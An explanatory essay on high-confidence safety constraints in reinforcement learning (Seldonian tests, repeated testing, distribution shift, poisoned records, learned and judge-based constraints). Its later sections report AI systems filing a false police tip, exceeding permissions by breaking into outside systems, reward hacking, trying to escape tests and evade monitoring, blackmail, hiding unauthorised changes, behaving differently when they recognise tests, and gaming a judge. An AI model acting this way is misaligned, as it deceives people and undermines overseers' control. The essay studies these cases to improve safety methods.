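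The algorithm gives no reason when it returns NSF, but engineers can often infer one from the estimates it used. Suppose the limit is harm in 5 per cent of episodes, with δ = 0.05, and the candidate causes harm in 45 of 1,000 held-out episodes. The estimate of 4.5 per cent is below the limit, but the t-based upper bound of 5.6 per cent is above it. At the same rate of harm, the candidate would pass with about 4,700 episodes, so the likely cause is too little data.

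If the candidate causes harm in 80 of the 1,000 episodes, even the 95 per cent lower bound on its rate of harm is 6.6 per cent. More test data would almost certainly confirm that this candidate is unacceptable. The search may have had too little data to find a better one, or a better one may not exist. Engineers can investigate by repeating the search on a quarter, half and all of the candidate data. If the predicted bounds keep moving towards the limit, more data should help. If they level off above it, the constraints probably conflict or the policies are not flexible enough.

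To find a conflict, engineers can drop one constraint at a time and search again. The delivery robot could satisfy its near-miss limit or an average delivery time of three minutes, but not both, so dropping either constraint would produce a candidate. If one constraint fails even on its own, it is too strict for the available policies. With a large neural network, however, a failed search doesn't prove that no acceptable policy exists. In a small problem with a known environment, the linear programme over visit frequencies can determine whether one exists.

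Held-out data used to diagnose a No Solution Found (NSF) result can't be reused for a valid safety test, so it is better to do as much of the diagnosis as possible on the candidate data.

The robot still needs a policy when the algorithm returns NSF. The Seldonian definition counts NSF as safe, but in practice the old policy usually stays in place. If that policy sends the robot down the short corridor on every trip, near misses will continue at twice the permitted rate. Engineers should therefore choose a fallback policy before training and check it against the same constraint. For this robot, the fallback could be to take the long corridor.

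### Running the algorithm many times

The limit δ applies to a single run. Suppose a warehouse collects new data and retrains its robot every month, with δ = 0.05. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of returning an unsafe policy and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe policy in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. No single month looks wrong, because each policy has passed a valid test. The 64 per cent figure is a worst case, since a run with a safe candidate can't return an unsafe policy.

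Runs that share data are not independent, and the corrected limit of kδ reaches 1 after 20 runs, at which point it gives no protection. Thomas notes that this limit may be too pessimistic, but adds that nobody had yet established whether the formula for independent runs also holds with shared data.

The remedy is to divide one δ among all the runs, as with a short list of policies. For 20 runs with a total of 0.05, each run gets 0.0025. At that level, a test with no harmful episodes needs about 600 episodes to support a limit of 1 per cent, only twice the 300 needed at 0.05.

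If the number of runs isn't known in advance, run k can use δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 0.05, the first three values are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the total never exceeds 0.05 no matter how many runs there are. The hundredth run would need about 1,200 harmless episodes.

A related mistake is to test one policy again and again as new episodes arrive, then stop as soon as it passes. Each look gives an unsafe policy another chance to be lucky. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a number of episodes fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on that are all valid together:

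Pr(true rate of harm ≤ U_m for every m) ≥ 1 − δ

One way to construct such a sequence is to bet against the claim that the policy is unsafe. Suppose the limit on the rate of harmful episodes is 1 per cent and the engineers start with an imaginary stake of 1. They multiply the stake by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, after each harmless episode and halve it after each harmful one. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. If the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe policy has at most a one in 20 chance of ever bringing the stake to 20.

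The engineers can check the stake after every episode and approve the policy once the stake reaches 20. This takes about 595 episodes if none is harmful, and each harmful one adds about 138. To get the confidence sequence, they repeat the calculation for other possible rates of harm and keep the rates that the bets have not yet ruled out. The sequence remains valid however many times they check one policy, but a new policy still needs its own share of δ.

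### Testing again after a failure

Reusing the held-out data is a more serious problem when the engineers use them to improve the model. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 60 of 1,000 held-out prompts, and the limit is 5 per cent. The engineers read the 60 answers, add those prompts to the training data and retrain the model. The new model answers all 1,000 prompts safely, but it could still give harmful answers to 6 per cent of prompts it has never seen. The typical sign of this problem is a sudden improvement on the old test without a similar improvement on new prompts.

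Collecting new safety data solves the problem. If that is too expensive, the developers can plan a fixed number of attempts, stop at the first pass, and tell whoever chooses the candidates only whether each one passed or failed. With three attempts, each test uses δ/3. The third candidate is then always chosen after the same feedback, two failures, so the held-out data can't otherwise influence the choice. If whoever chooses the candidates also sees scores or individual answers, the next candidate can depend on the data in many more ways, and dividing δ by three is no longer enough to preserve the guarantee.

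### Choosing and testing on the same data

SNPL deals with this dependence by adding random noise to the selection, so that it can choose and test a policy on the whole dataset. The user supplies a finite list of policies, including a baseline, and specifies which outcomes must not get worse by more than a stated proportion. These are called guardrails. The algorithm then works in two stages:

1. For each policy, it computes a lower bound on every guardrail's margin of safety. It adds noise to the smallest of these bounds and shortlists the policy if the result exceeds a threshold that is also noisy.
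2. It recomputes the bounds for the shortlisted policies at a slightly stricter confidence level, this time without noise. It returns the policy with the best estimated result among those that pass, or the baseline if none does.

With 12,000 records and the paper's settings, the noise ensures that changing one record can raise the probability of any particular shortlist by at most about 0.1 per cent. The shortlist therefore contains little information about chance features of the dataset, and a small correction can account for that information. For an overall error limit of 10 per cent, the final bounds must use a limit of about 8 per cent.

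The main experiment used data from a randomised trial of text-message notifications at a large consumer technology company. The candidates were 2,949 policies for deciding who should receive messages. A new policy had to retain users at least as well as the baseline and raise costs by no more than 50 per cent. The researchers ran 300 simulations at each sample size, drawing records from a set of about 13,000, and treated estimates from the trial as the true values.

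With strict bounds and 12,000 records, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3 per cent of simulations. The other methods, which either split the data or tested every policy with a correction for the number of tests, did so in at most 34 per cent. SNPL never returned a policy that broke a guardrail. But with approximate bounds and 500 records or fewer, one version of data splitting had an error rate of up to 44 per cent, above the limit of 10 per cent.

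Data splitting did badly because the effects were small compared with the noise, so a policy that looked safe in one part of the data often failed in the other. When the researchers simulated data with clearer effects, the ranking reversed. With 2,500 policies, SNPL found an improvement in 20 per cent of simulations, compared with 51 per cent for the best version of data splitting and 54 per cent for testing every policy. A user therefore has to choose a method that suits the problem in advance, because trying all three and keeping whichever passes would be another form of repeated testing.

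SNPL's guarantee is Seldonian because it limits the probability of returning an unacceptable policy. It also covers all the guardrails together, whereas Seldonian algorithms normally have a separate δ for each constraint. But SNPL handles only one-step decisions and a finite list of policies, and it needs data from an experiment in which every option had a known chance of being chosen. Two runs on the same data can also return different policies because of the noise.

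### A world that differs from the data

All these tests assume that the policy will face the same conditions that produced the data. If it doesn't, harm after release may rise above the tested limit even when the test was done correctly.

The simplest change is in who uses the system. Suppose a policy harms 2 per cent of people in group A and 10 per cent in group B. If 10 per cent of the test data come from group B, the overall rate is 2.8 per cent, within a limit of 5 per cent. If group B later makes up half of the users, the overall rate rises to 6 per cent, although the policy treats each person as before. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) address this kind of change in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*.

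Engineers who know the new proportions can reweight the test results to match them. If they know only a range, they can test the worst case within it. In this example, the policy stays within the limit if group B makes up at most 37.5 per cent of users. A separate limit for each group would hold for any mix of groups, but it needs enough data from the smallest group. None of these remedies helps if people within a group begin to behave differently.

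Conditions can also change gradually. Suppose the robot's rate of near misses over four months is 3, 3.7, 4.4 and 5.1 per cent, because the building is getting busier. The average is about 4 per cent, so a test that pools the months could approve the policy under a limit of 5 per cent, just as the rate starts to exceed that limit. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) extends Seldonian algorithms to decision problems that change smoothly over time. The change must be smooth because the method relies on trends in past records, which can't be used to predict a sudden change such as a corridor opening to the public overnight.

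Chandak and colleagues describe their work as first steps, and progress since seems limited. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning In Non-stationary Environments* (2026) still calls the combination of safety and continual learning "comparatively unexplored". It adds that a physical system must not break its safety constraints, even briefly, while it adapts.

A policy may also have to work in environments it was not trained on. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents Seldonian algorithms that train on one set of environments and give probabilistic guarantees for others drawn from the same distribution. For a delivery robot, each building could be an environment. Even with a thousand trips in each of five buildings, engineers would have a sample of only five buildings. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the policy is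 unacceptable in at most 10 per cent of buildings, they would need to test it in 29 randomly chosen buildings and find it acceptable in all of them (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05). If all 29 were offices, the result would not apply to a hospital.

After release, the main protection is to keep measuring. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends monitoring with conformal martingales, which build up evidence of a change much as the bets described above do. Monitoring can only detect a change after it has begun, so the engineers also need a fallback that remains safe under the new conditions.

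### Errors in the records

A safety test can also fail because some of its records are wrong. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) examined how much false data it takes to make a safety test approve a policy worse than the current one. They found that some existing tests were extremely sensitive to even a few bad records.

In the worst case, somebody corrupts the data on purpose, but accidents such as illegible doctors' notes, missing entries and faulty devices can do damage too. Importance sampling adds to the risk because an error in one heavily weighted episode can move the whole estimate. If a policy passes the safety test only because of a handful of records, engineers should check those records by hand, although a genuine rare event can look like an error.

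Ozisik and Thomas propose Panacea, an algorithm that caps the importance weights so that no record can have too much influence. The user must state the largest number of records that might be corrupt and how much distortion is tolerable, and the algorithm calculates the cap from these. In a simple grid and a diabetes simulation, Panacea was considerably more robust than the same tests without a cap.

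The guarantee no longer applies if the user underestimates the number of bad records. Ozisik and Thomas suggest basing this estimate on known error rates for the software that processes the data. A tighter cap gives more protection but discards more of the genuine evidence for a good new policy, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often.

### Regulating a policy that already exists

A Seldonian algorithm either approves a candidate or rejects it. *Conformal Policy Control* instead reduces the difference between a new policy and one already known to be safe until the estimated risk is acceptable. It needs to know the probabilities with which both policies choose their actions, but not how anyone trained the new one. The regulated policy is:

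π_β(a | s) ∝ min(π_new(a | s), β × π_safe(a | s))

The number β limits how much more likely an action can become than it was under the safe policy, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy sends the delivery robot through the short corridor on 10 per cent of trips and the new policy on 90 per cent. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.1 for the short corridor and 0.1 for the long one, which rescale to one half each. The expected rate of near misses then equals the limit of 0.05. As β increases, the resulting policy moves from the safe policy towards the new one.

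The algorithm estimates the unknown true risk by reweighting records from the safe policy. It starts with a very small β and raises it gradually, stopping before the estimate exceeds the user's limit. The estimate includes an allowance for the next outcome being as bad as possible. To act, the program can draw an action from the new policy and sometimes reject it and draw again, which takes extra computing time. A user who wants a different limit has to choose β again but doesn't have to retrain.

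The researchers tested the method on two kinds of task. In the first, a program chose which data to collect next from three datasets, and at most 20 per cent of its choices were allowed to break a constraint. The method met this limit while improving the program's predictions. In the second, a small language model designed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on molecular design. Without regulation, over 80 per cent of its designs soon became infeasible. With regulation, the rate followed the user's limit, and limits above 60 per cent led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These results are evidence that the method can control a rate, but not that it is ready for dangerous tasks, because an infeasible design in a simulation harms nobody.

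The guarantee also differs, because *Conformal Policy Control* limits the average risk over all the datasets the user might have collected, whereas a Seldonian algorithm limits how often training returns a policy whose risk is too high. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and nine out of ten datasets lead to a policy with a risk of 2 per cent, while the tenth leads to one with a risk of 30 per cent. The average risk is 4.8 per cent, which is within the limit, but the Seldonian condition with δ = 0.05 fails because one run in ten exceeds the limit. Conversely, if 95 runs in 100 return a policy with a risk of 5 per cent and the other five return one that always causes harm, the Seldonian condition holds, but the average risk is 9.75 per cent.

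The method is less cautious because it gives up confidence in the individual run. The paper shows this with a related procedure that removes doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers. Over 25 random splits of the data, the procedure held the average share of false claims at or below each target. It also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including one with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more.

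The average is not guaranteed to stay within the limit either, because the theorem adds a term that depends on how much β would change if one record were replaced. If the average change is 2 per cent and the worst possible loss is 1, a limit of 5 per cent becomes 6.9 per cent. The exact weights in the theorem also take too much computation, so the software approximates them. The method also needs an initial policy whose true risk is below the limit, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can start without one and return NSF.

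The choice between the two guarantees depends partly on how often the user will repeat the process. A company that recalibrates a system every week with fresh data can expect good and bad weeks to average out. A patient who receives one dosing policy based on one set of records has more reason to want a limit on the chance that that policy is unsafe.

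## Safety conditions that cannot be written as constraints

The safeguards described so far require a condition that someone has already written as a formula. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, and does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The framework is meant for users who know what they want to avoid but have no effective way to tell the algorithm. Even for these users, according to the 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues, it is generally impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur.

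A safety condition can fall outside the method for several reasons, which need different remedies. People may not have thought of the harm, or they may recognise it but have no agreed way to measure it. The condition may concern something that can't be determined from recorded behaviour, such as a model's aims. Or the user may have an exact formula that the algorithm can't accept.

### A harm that nobody foresaw

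On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a routine test in which it had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

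In a false tip to Philadelphia police, an AI model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. But the page described no suspect, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*. The model left the optional name and contact boxes blank, and the tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

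These rules were written instructions, not constraints used in training. If designers had turned each of the five forbidden actions into a cost with a limit of zero, the episode with the false tip could still have passed. It includes no login, new account, personal data or purchase, so its total cost would be zero unless somebody counted a false tip as destructive. A safety test would treat that zero as evidence that the policy is safe. More data or a smaller δ would not change this, because the list has no separate cost for false tips.

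That cost is easy to write once the harm has happened. For example, it could be 1 for every form that the model submits to a public authority without permission. Whether it is acceptable to learn about a harm from its first instance depends on how bad that instance is. A tip in a spam folder does little harm, but the same gap in the rules of a robot or a medical system could injure someone before anyone added the missing cost.

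### A harm with no agreed measure

People can often recognise unfair treatment but disagree about how to measure it. The discrimination statistic in the hiring example compares the average prediction errors for two groups, and Thomas and colleagues do not suggest that it captures every type of discrimination. Suppose all the predictions for group A are exactly right, while half the predictions for group B are one point too high and the other half are one point too low. The average error is zero in both groups, so the statistic is zero and the predictions meet any limit on it. However, only people in group B gain or lose jobs because of prediction errors.

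The user could also limit the average squared error in each group, which would rule out these predictions. But every such measure is a proxy for a broader idea of fairness, and a learner only has to satisfy the measure. A learner may also find policies that score well because they do harm that the measure doesn't capture.

A constraint can encourage this, as in the delivery robot example. Suppose the only record of near misses comes from a forward-facing camera, and the robot can also drive backwards, which takes a minute longer.

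| Policy | Return | Recorded near misses | Actual near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, forwards | 8 | 10% | 10% |
| Short corridor on half of trips, forwards | 6 | 5% | 5% |
| Short corridor, backwards | 7 | 1% | 15% |

Without a constraint, the robot drives forwards through the short corridor, and its actual near-miss rate is 10 per cent. If recorded near misses are limited to 5 per cent, the best permitted policy is to drive backwards, so the constraint raises the actual rate to 15 per cent. A safety test on new trips would correctly show a recorded rate of about 1 per cent, and more trips would only make that result more certain. In general, a constraint stops discouraging harmful behaviour that earns a high return if the learner can keep that behaviour out of the measure.

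Designers of large training systems do leave loopholes of this kind. In April 2026, Anthropic paused changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to review them. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that more than 10 per cent of the environments in use had problems such as broken tasks, configuration errors or reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task.

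The company then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model tried to escape from its test environment, attack internal and outside systems, change its own reward function and evade safety monitoring. It had not behaved comparably before this training. The faults were in rewards and tasks, so the 10 per cent is not a failure rate for constraints. But the cost functions used in constraints have to come from the same designers and environments, and I see no reason to expect those functions to have fewer loopholes.

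### What recorded behaviour does not show

A safety test uses recorded episodes to estimate g(θ). Suppose two policies choose actions with the same probabilities in every situation that can arise in the test, but behave differently elsewhere. Their test results will follow the same distribution, so the test is equally likely to pass either policy. If one policy behaves well only during tests, 1,000 harmless test episodes support an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on its rate of harm during tests, but no limit on its rate of harm in use. Reweighting the records can correct for a different mix of users, but it doesn't help with this problem because the records contain no examples of how the policy behaves outside tests.

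Developers already have trouble telling whether a language model's test behaviour is typical. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), quoted in Willison (2025), explains why the company did not publish full results from three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model's output often stated that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them as tests when its output did not say so, and therefore did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations.

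Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive of a fictional company in 96 of 100 runs of one version of the original blackmail test. It also reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that several later models had never done so. Anthropic warned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the results, and that the improvement did not guarantee safety in other situations.

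A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested other situations. In one simulated research task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and hid them in 11. The researchers had selected scenarios that produced failures, and they caution against ranking models on 20 runs each. The result shows why a low rate of harm in one scenario cannot replace a condition on a model's aims. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's improvement extends to new scenarios, because Gemini is another company's model.

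The problem can also arise when a model treats real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The task in such an exercise is to break into the target, so a record of successful attacks doesn't show whether the model would hold back if it recognised that the target belonged to an outsider.

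Anthropic examined the models' reasoning and questioned them afterwards. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 considered in only 1 per cent of its reasoning blocks that the target might belong to an unrelated party. Asked about the system later, the model answered 79 per cent of the time that someone had built it for the exercise, and 21 per cent that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise. Designers could turn such answers into a constraint cost, but the answers are also behaviour, so a model could learn to give reassuring ones.

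### A formula the algorithm does not accept

The algorithm in the insulin experiment accepts only conditions that compare the average score per episode under the new policy and the present one, where each episode is one day. Suppose a doctor wants a patient's daily average blood sugar to vary no more from day to day under the new policy than under the present one. The doctor can write this condition exactly, as a limit on the variance of the daily averages. But the algorithm can't accept it, because variation between days can't be measured from a single day, so no daily score has the variance as its average.

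Designers can sometimes write such a condition as a constraint by redefining the episode. If days are independent, half the squared difference between two days' values equals the variance on average, so a pair of days can serve as one episode. Pairing greatly reduces the data, because the 150 days of records contain only 75 separate pairs. Each candidate policy covers a quarter of the original range of settings, so both days fall within a given candidate's range in about one pair out of 16. That leaves about five pairs for each candidate, compared with 38 single days for the original constraint.

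Thomas and colleagues mention data-driven robust optimisation, which also gives high-probability guarantees, but only for convex constraints. A constraint is convex if every point on a straight line between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. The method also handles only some objectives, and these do not include the ones in their paper's examples.

### What rewards and constraints can express

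*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines which goals designers can express with an ordinary reward, a single number that depends on the current state and action. In their definition, a reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. They require the full ranking, not just the same best policy, because learners rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

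They prove that a constrained goal has no such reward except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. Their version of the goal ranks any policy that meets the limit above any policy that misses it. It ranks the policies that meet the limit by return, and the others by how close they come to meeting it.

The delivery robot gives a simple example. If p is the probability of taking the short corridor, then any reward for the two routes leads to an expected return of:

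p × r_short + (1 − p) × r_long

This is a straight line in p, so the ranking either rises or falls all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, unless all policies tie. But under the near-miss limit, the ranking should rise until p = 0.5 and then drop sharply. No choice of r_short and r_long produces that order. A constraint removes this limitation because the designers state the reward and the limit separately.

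Attitudes to risk are harder to express. Many people would prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra point is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second reward can reproduce such a curve across all conceivable episodes. The new totals can only be the old ones rescaled and shifted. The difficulty is that whether a gamble is sensible may depend on how much the learner has already earned, which an ordinary reward doesn't take into account.

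Whether a constraint solves this depends on its form. A 10 per cent limit on the probability of earning less than 1 rules out the gamble, which earns nothing half the time. A limit on expected cost may not be enough, because a cost, like a reward, depends only on the current state and action. For that limit to work, designers would have to add the return so far to the state, as they do for conditions about memory.

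Some goals concern what a policy could do, rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call these goals modal and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose the delivery robot can go through a fire door, which in one building locks behind it and cuts it off from the depot, but in another stays open. The position just beyond the door should carry a penalty in the first building but not in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that some ordinary reward matches a modal goal in any one environment, but that no single reward matches it in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on the environment.

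An ordinary cost has the same limitation, since the position beyond the door needs a cost of 1 in one building and 0 in the other. Engineers who know the building can list the positions with no way back, but reinforcement learning is largely meant for places that nobody has mapped. A specialised algorithm can instead learn how the environment responds to actions and use this to estimate whether a return is possible, though the constraint is then only as reliable as the estimate. Skalse and Abate outline one approach and cite earlier algorithms for particular modal goals.

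These results assume that somebody already has an exact ranking of policies, so they apply only to goals that are hard to put in the right form. A more expressive formula would not have led anyone to add police tips to the list of forbidden actions.

### Recognising harm instead of predicting it

Thomas and colleagues can answer the complaint that users cannot specify harm in advance by saying that users only have to recognise it in recorded episodes. This is a good answer when a harm has no formula. A hotel manager can't define rudeness mathematically but can read 1,000 conversations and mark the rude ones. The share marked as rude is then a number that a safety test can bound. People will disagree about some conversations, as the crowdworkers did about harmful answers, but the user can settle this with a rule such as a majority vote.

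The answer is weaker when nobody is looking for the harm. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company's security review had a similar problem. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which an initial scan had found signs of internet access.

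A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need over 17 years to read 9.2 million. For systems of this size, a model classifies most of the transcripts, and its mistakes become mistakes in the constraint.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constrained learning tries to avoid writing the condition at all. An expert performs the task safely, and an algorithm works out which constraint the expert was following. In the form that *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts, the designers supply the reward, and the algorithm looks for the cost function c that maximises:

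J(π̂, c) − J(π_E, c)

J(π, c) is the expected total cost of policy π under cost function c, π̂ is the learner's current policy and π_E is the expert's. Suppose skilled operators steer the delivery robot by remote control and use the short corridor only when it is empty. A learner rewarded only for speed always uses it. The learner and the operators differ most in how often they enter the corridor when people are there, so the algorithm puts a cost on entering an occupied corridor and retrains the learner. It repeats this until it cannot find a cost function under which the learner does worse than the operators.

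Imitation learning can find rules that operators follow but have never put into words. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) reports that the learned policies complied with several types of constraint at once and could generalise.

The same approach can also recover rules about order. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, use it to learn formulas in temporal logic, the language of the hospital robot's rule about never entering the kitchen after the waste room. Their program combines and alters candidate formulas over several generations, and gives each one this score:

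share of the learner's episodes that violate the formula × (1 if every demonstration satisfies it, otherwise 0)

The method then trains a new policy under the best formula, adds that policy's episodes to the comparison and searches again. On four simulated tasks, it had the lowest violation scores of the methods compared, and its returns were close to the experts'. One learned rule also worked on a real robot arm, which had to insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact.

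The scoring rule suggests that a learned constraint can go wrong in two ways. First, a careless demonstration can disqualify the correct formula. If 60 of 100 learner episodes violate that formula and every demonstration satisfies it, it scores 0.6, but a single demonstration that violates it reduces the score to zero. Second, the learned formula can be too broad. If none of the demonstrators ever went into the kitchen, "never enter the kitchen" scores at least as well as the true rule, because every episode that breaks the true rule also breaks this one. The program also subtracts points for long formulas, which further favours the broader rule. Cho and colleagues compare formulas with the learner's successive policies partly to avoid excessive caution, but the data still can't distinguish two rules if nobody has visited the situations where they differ.

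Demonstrations also mix rules with preferences. The operators might avoid a corridor because its carpet slows the robot down, and an algorithm without that information could infer a safety rule from their choice. According to *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), existing methods that learn constraints and rewards together assume that all the demonstrations come from one type of expert and that the expert's reward is known. The paper's method sorts the demonstrations into groups. It then learns separate preferences for each group and one set of constraints for all of them, so it could still learn a preference that every group shares as a constraint.

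Moving a learned constraint to another machine creates a further problem. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that an algorithm learning a constraint from demonstrations recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set in which failure has already happened. The larger set depends on how the demonstrator's machine moves.

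For example, suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop (2²/(2 × 1)), so careful operators never let it get closer than that to a wall at full speed. The algorithm learns to forbid distances below 2 metres at that speed. A heavier robot that slows down half as quickly needs 4 metres. The learned constraint allows it to be 3 metres from the wall at full speed, when a crash is already unavoidable. For a robot that slows down twice as quickly as the first, and so can stop in 1 metre, the constraint is needlessly strict. A rule against touching the wall would be correct for all three robots.

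The learned cost is useful on the original robot because it keeps a new policy out of hopeless situations without the robot having to crash to discover them. But it isn't a general statement of what the operators wanted to avoid. A Seldonian test doesn't correct this, because it only bounds the learned cost.

Demonstrations would probably not have prevented the police tip. People performing sample tasks on random web pages would rarely encounter an unsolved murder, and if neither they nor the learner encountered one in training, the algorithm would have nothing to compare. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses the separate problem of having no examples of unsafe behaviour.

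### Constraints in plain language

Designers can also write a rule as a sentence and have a language model judge whether each episode breaks it. If the judge gives a score of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, designers can constrain the average score like any other cost. A sentence can cover cases that its author never listed. For example, a capable judge could recognise that "Do not give false information to public officials" applies to a police tip, a tax form and a building permit application.

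The wording of the instructions still matters. In the police case, they included a general ban on submitting anything destructive, but it's unclear whether a judge would have applied this to a false tip presented as helpful. In an article for The Conversation, the law professor Anat Lior argues that instructions to an AI agent are never complete. A person told not to log in or buy anything would still know not to invent an eyewitness account, but the model acted as if anything not on the list was allowed.

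A model may break a clearly worded rule if the rule is only an instruction. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The company attributes most of the incidents to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete the task under that restriction. An instruction is part of the model's input, and training may have taught the model to give more weight to finishing the task. Using the written rule as a cost during training would address this directly, but the result would then depend on the judge that decides whether the rule was broken.

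Suppose a judge catches 70 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable episodes. If 4 per cent of a policy's episodes break the rule, the judge will flag 0.7 × 4 + 0.01 × 96, or about 3.8 per cent. Engineers who know these error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (flagged rate − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01)

This gives the correct 4 per cent. Now suppose further training against the judge teaches the model to break the rule in ways the judge usually misses. The model now breaks the rule in 10 per cent of episodes, but the judge catches only 20 per cent of these violations. The flagged rate falls to 2.9 per cent, and the formula gives an estimate of 2.8 per cent. The policy looks safer, although it breaks the rule two and a half times as often. To detect this, engineers would have to remeasure the judge's error rates on the new policy's episodes, by having people check a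 random sample that includes episodes the judge passed.

A judge can also act as a filter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it after the break-ins, so it guards against a type of harm the company had already seen.

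### Limits on side effects

A broad limit on side effects is the most direct attempt to prevent harms that nobody listed. Designers of a cleaning robot can't name every object it might damage, but they can penalise any change that the robot can't undo. Skalse and Abate point out that such limits are naturally modal, because they concern what remains possible. They add that these limits can make a learner's behaviour more robust to mistakes in the reward. They also suggest that a robot trained in simulation should be told to avoid risky states rather than unsafe ones, since an imperfect simulator may understate the danger.

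It is hard to decide which changes should count. Many useful actions, such as sending a message, cutting wood or giving an injection, are hard to reverse, so under a strict limit the robot does very little. If designers make exceptions for the task, they again have to foresee which irreversible changes are harmless. The limit also covers only the changes that the learner's state records. A robot that tracks the positions of objects but not their condition could crack a vase, put it back in the same place and register no side effect.

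In the police case, a ban on actions the model couldn't undo would have stopped the tip, because the model had no way to withdraw a submitted form. It would also have stopped every other form submission, including harmless ones that the test was meant to cover. A limit on the change that actually followed would have allowed the tip, which ended up in a spam folder. A suitable limit would have to be based on what could have happened if a detective had read the tip. That depends on how the police handle tips, which the model couldn't observe from a web page.

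Lior proposes telling agents what they may do, as well as what they may not. As a constraint, this means a cost of 1 for any action that isn't on an approved list. An unforeseen action then counts as a violation by default, so gaps in the list make the agent less useful instead of less safe. The protection depends on how detailed the list is. If an entry is just "fill in forms", the list permits the false tip. If the entries are individual websites, somebody has to approve each one.

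Exame reports that after the incidents, Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. This rule would have prevented the false tip without anyone having to anticipate the use of police websites, though it also limits what the company can learn about its models' behaviour on live sites. Someone still needs to check that the rule is in force, because the four break-ins all happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access.
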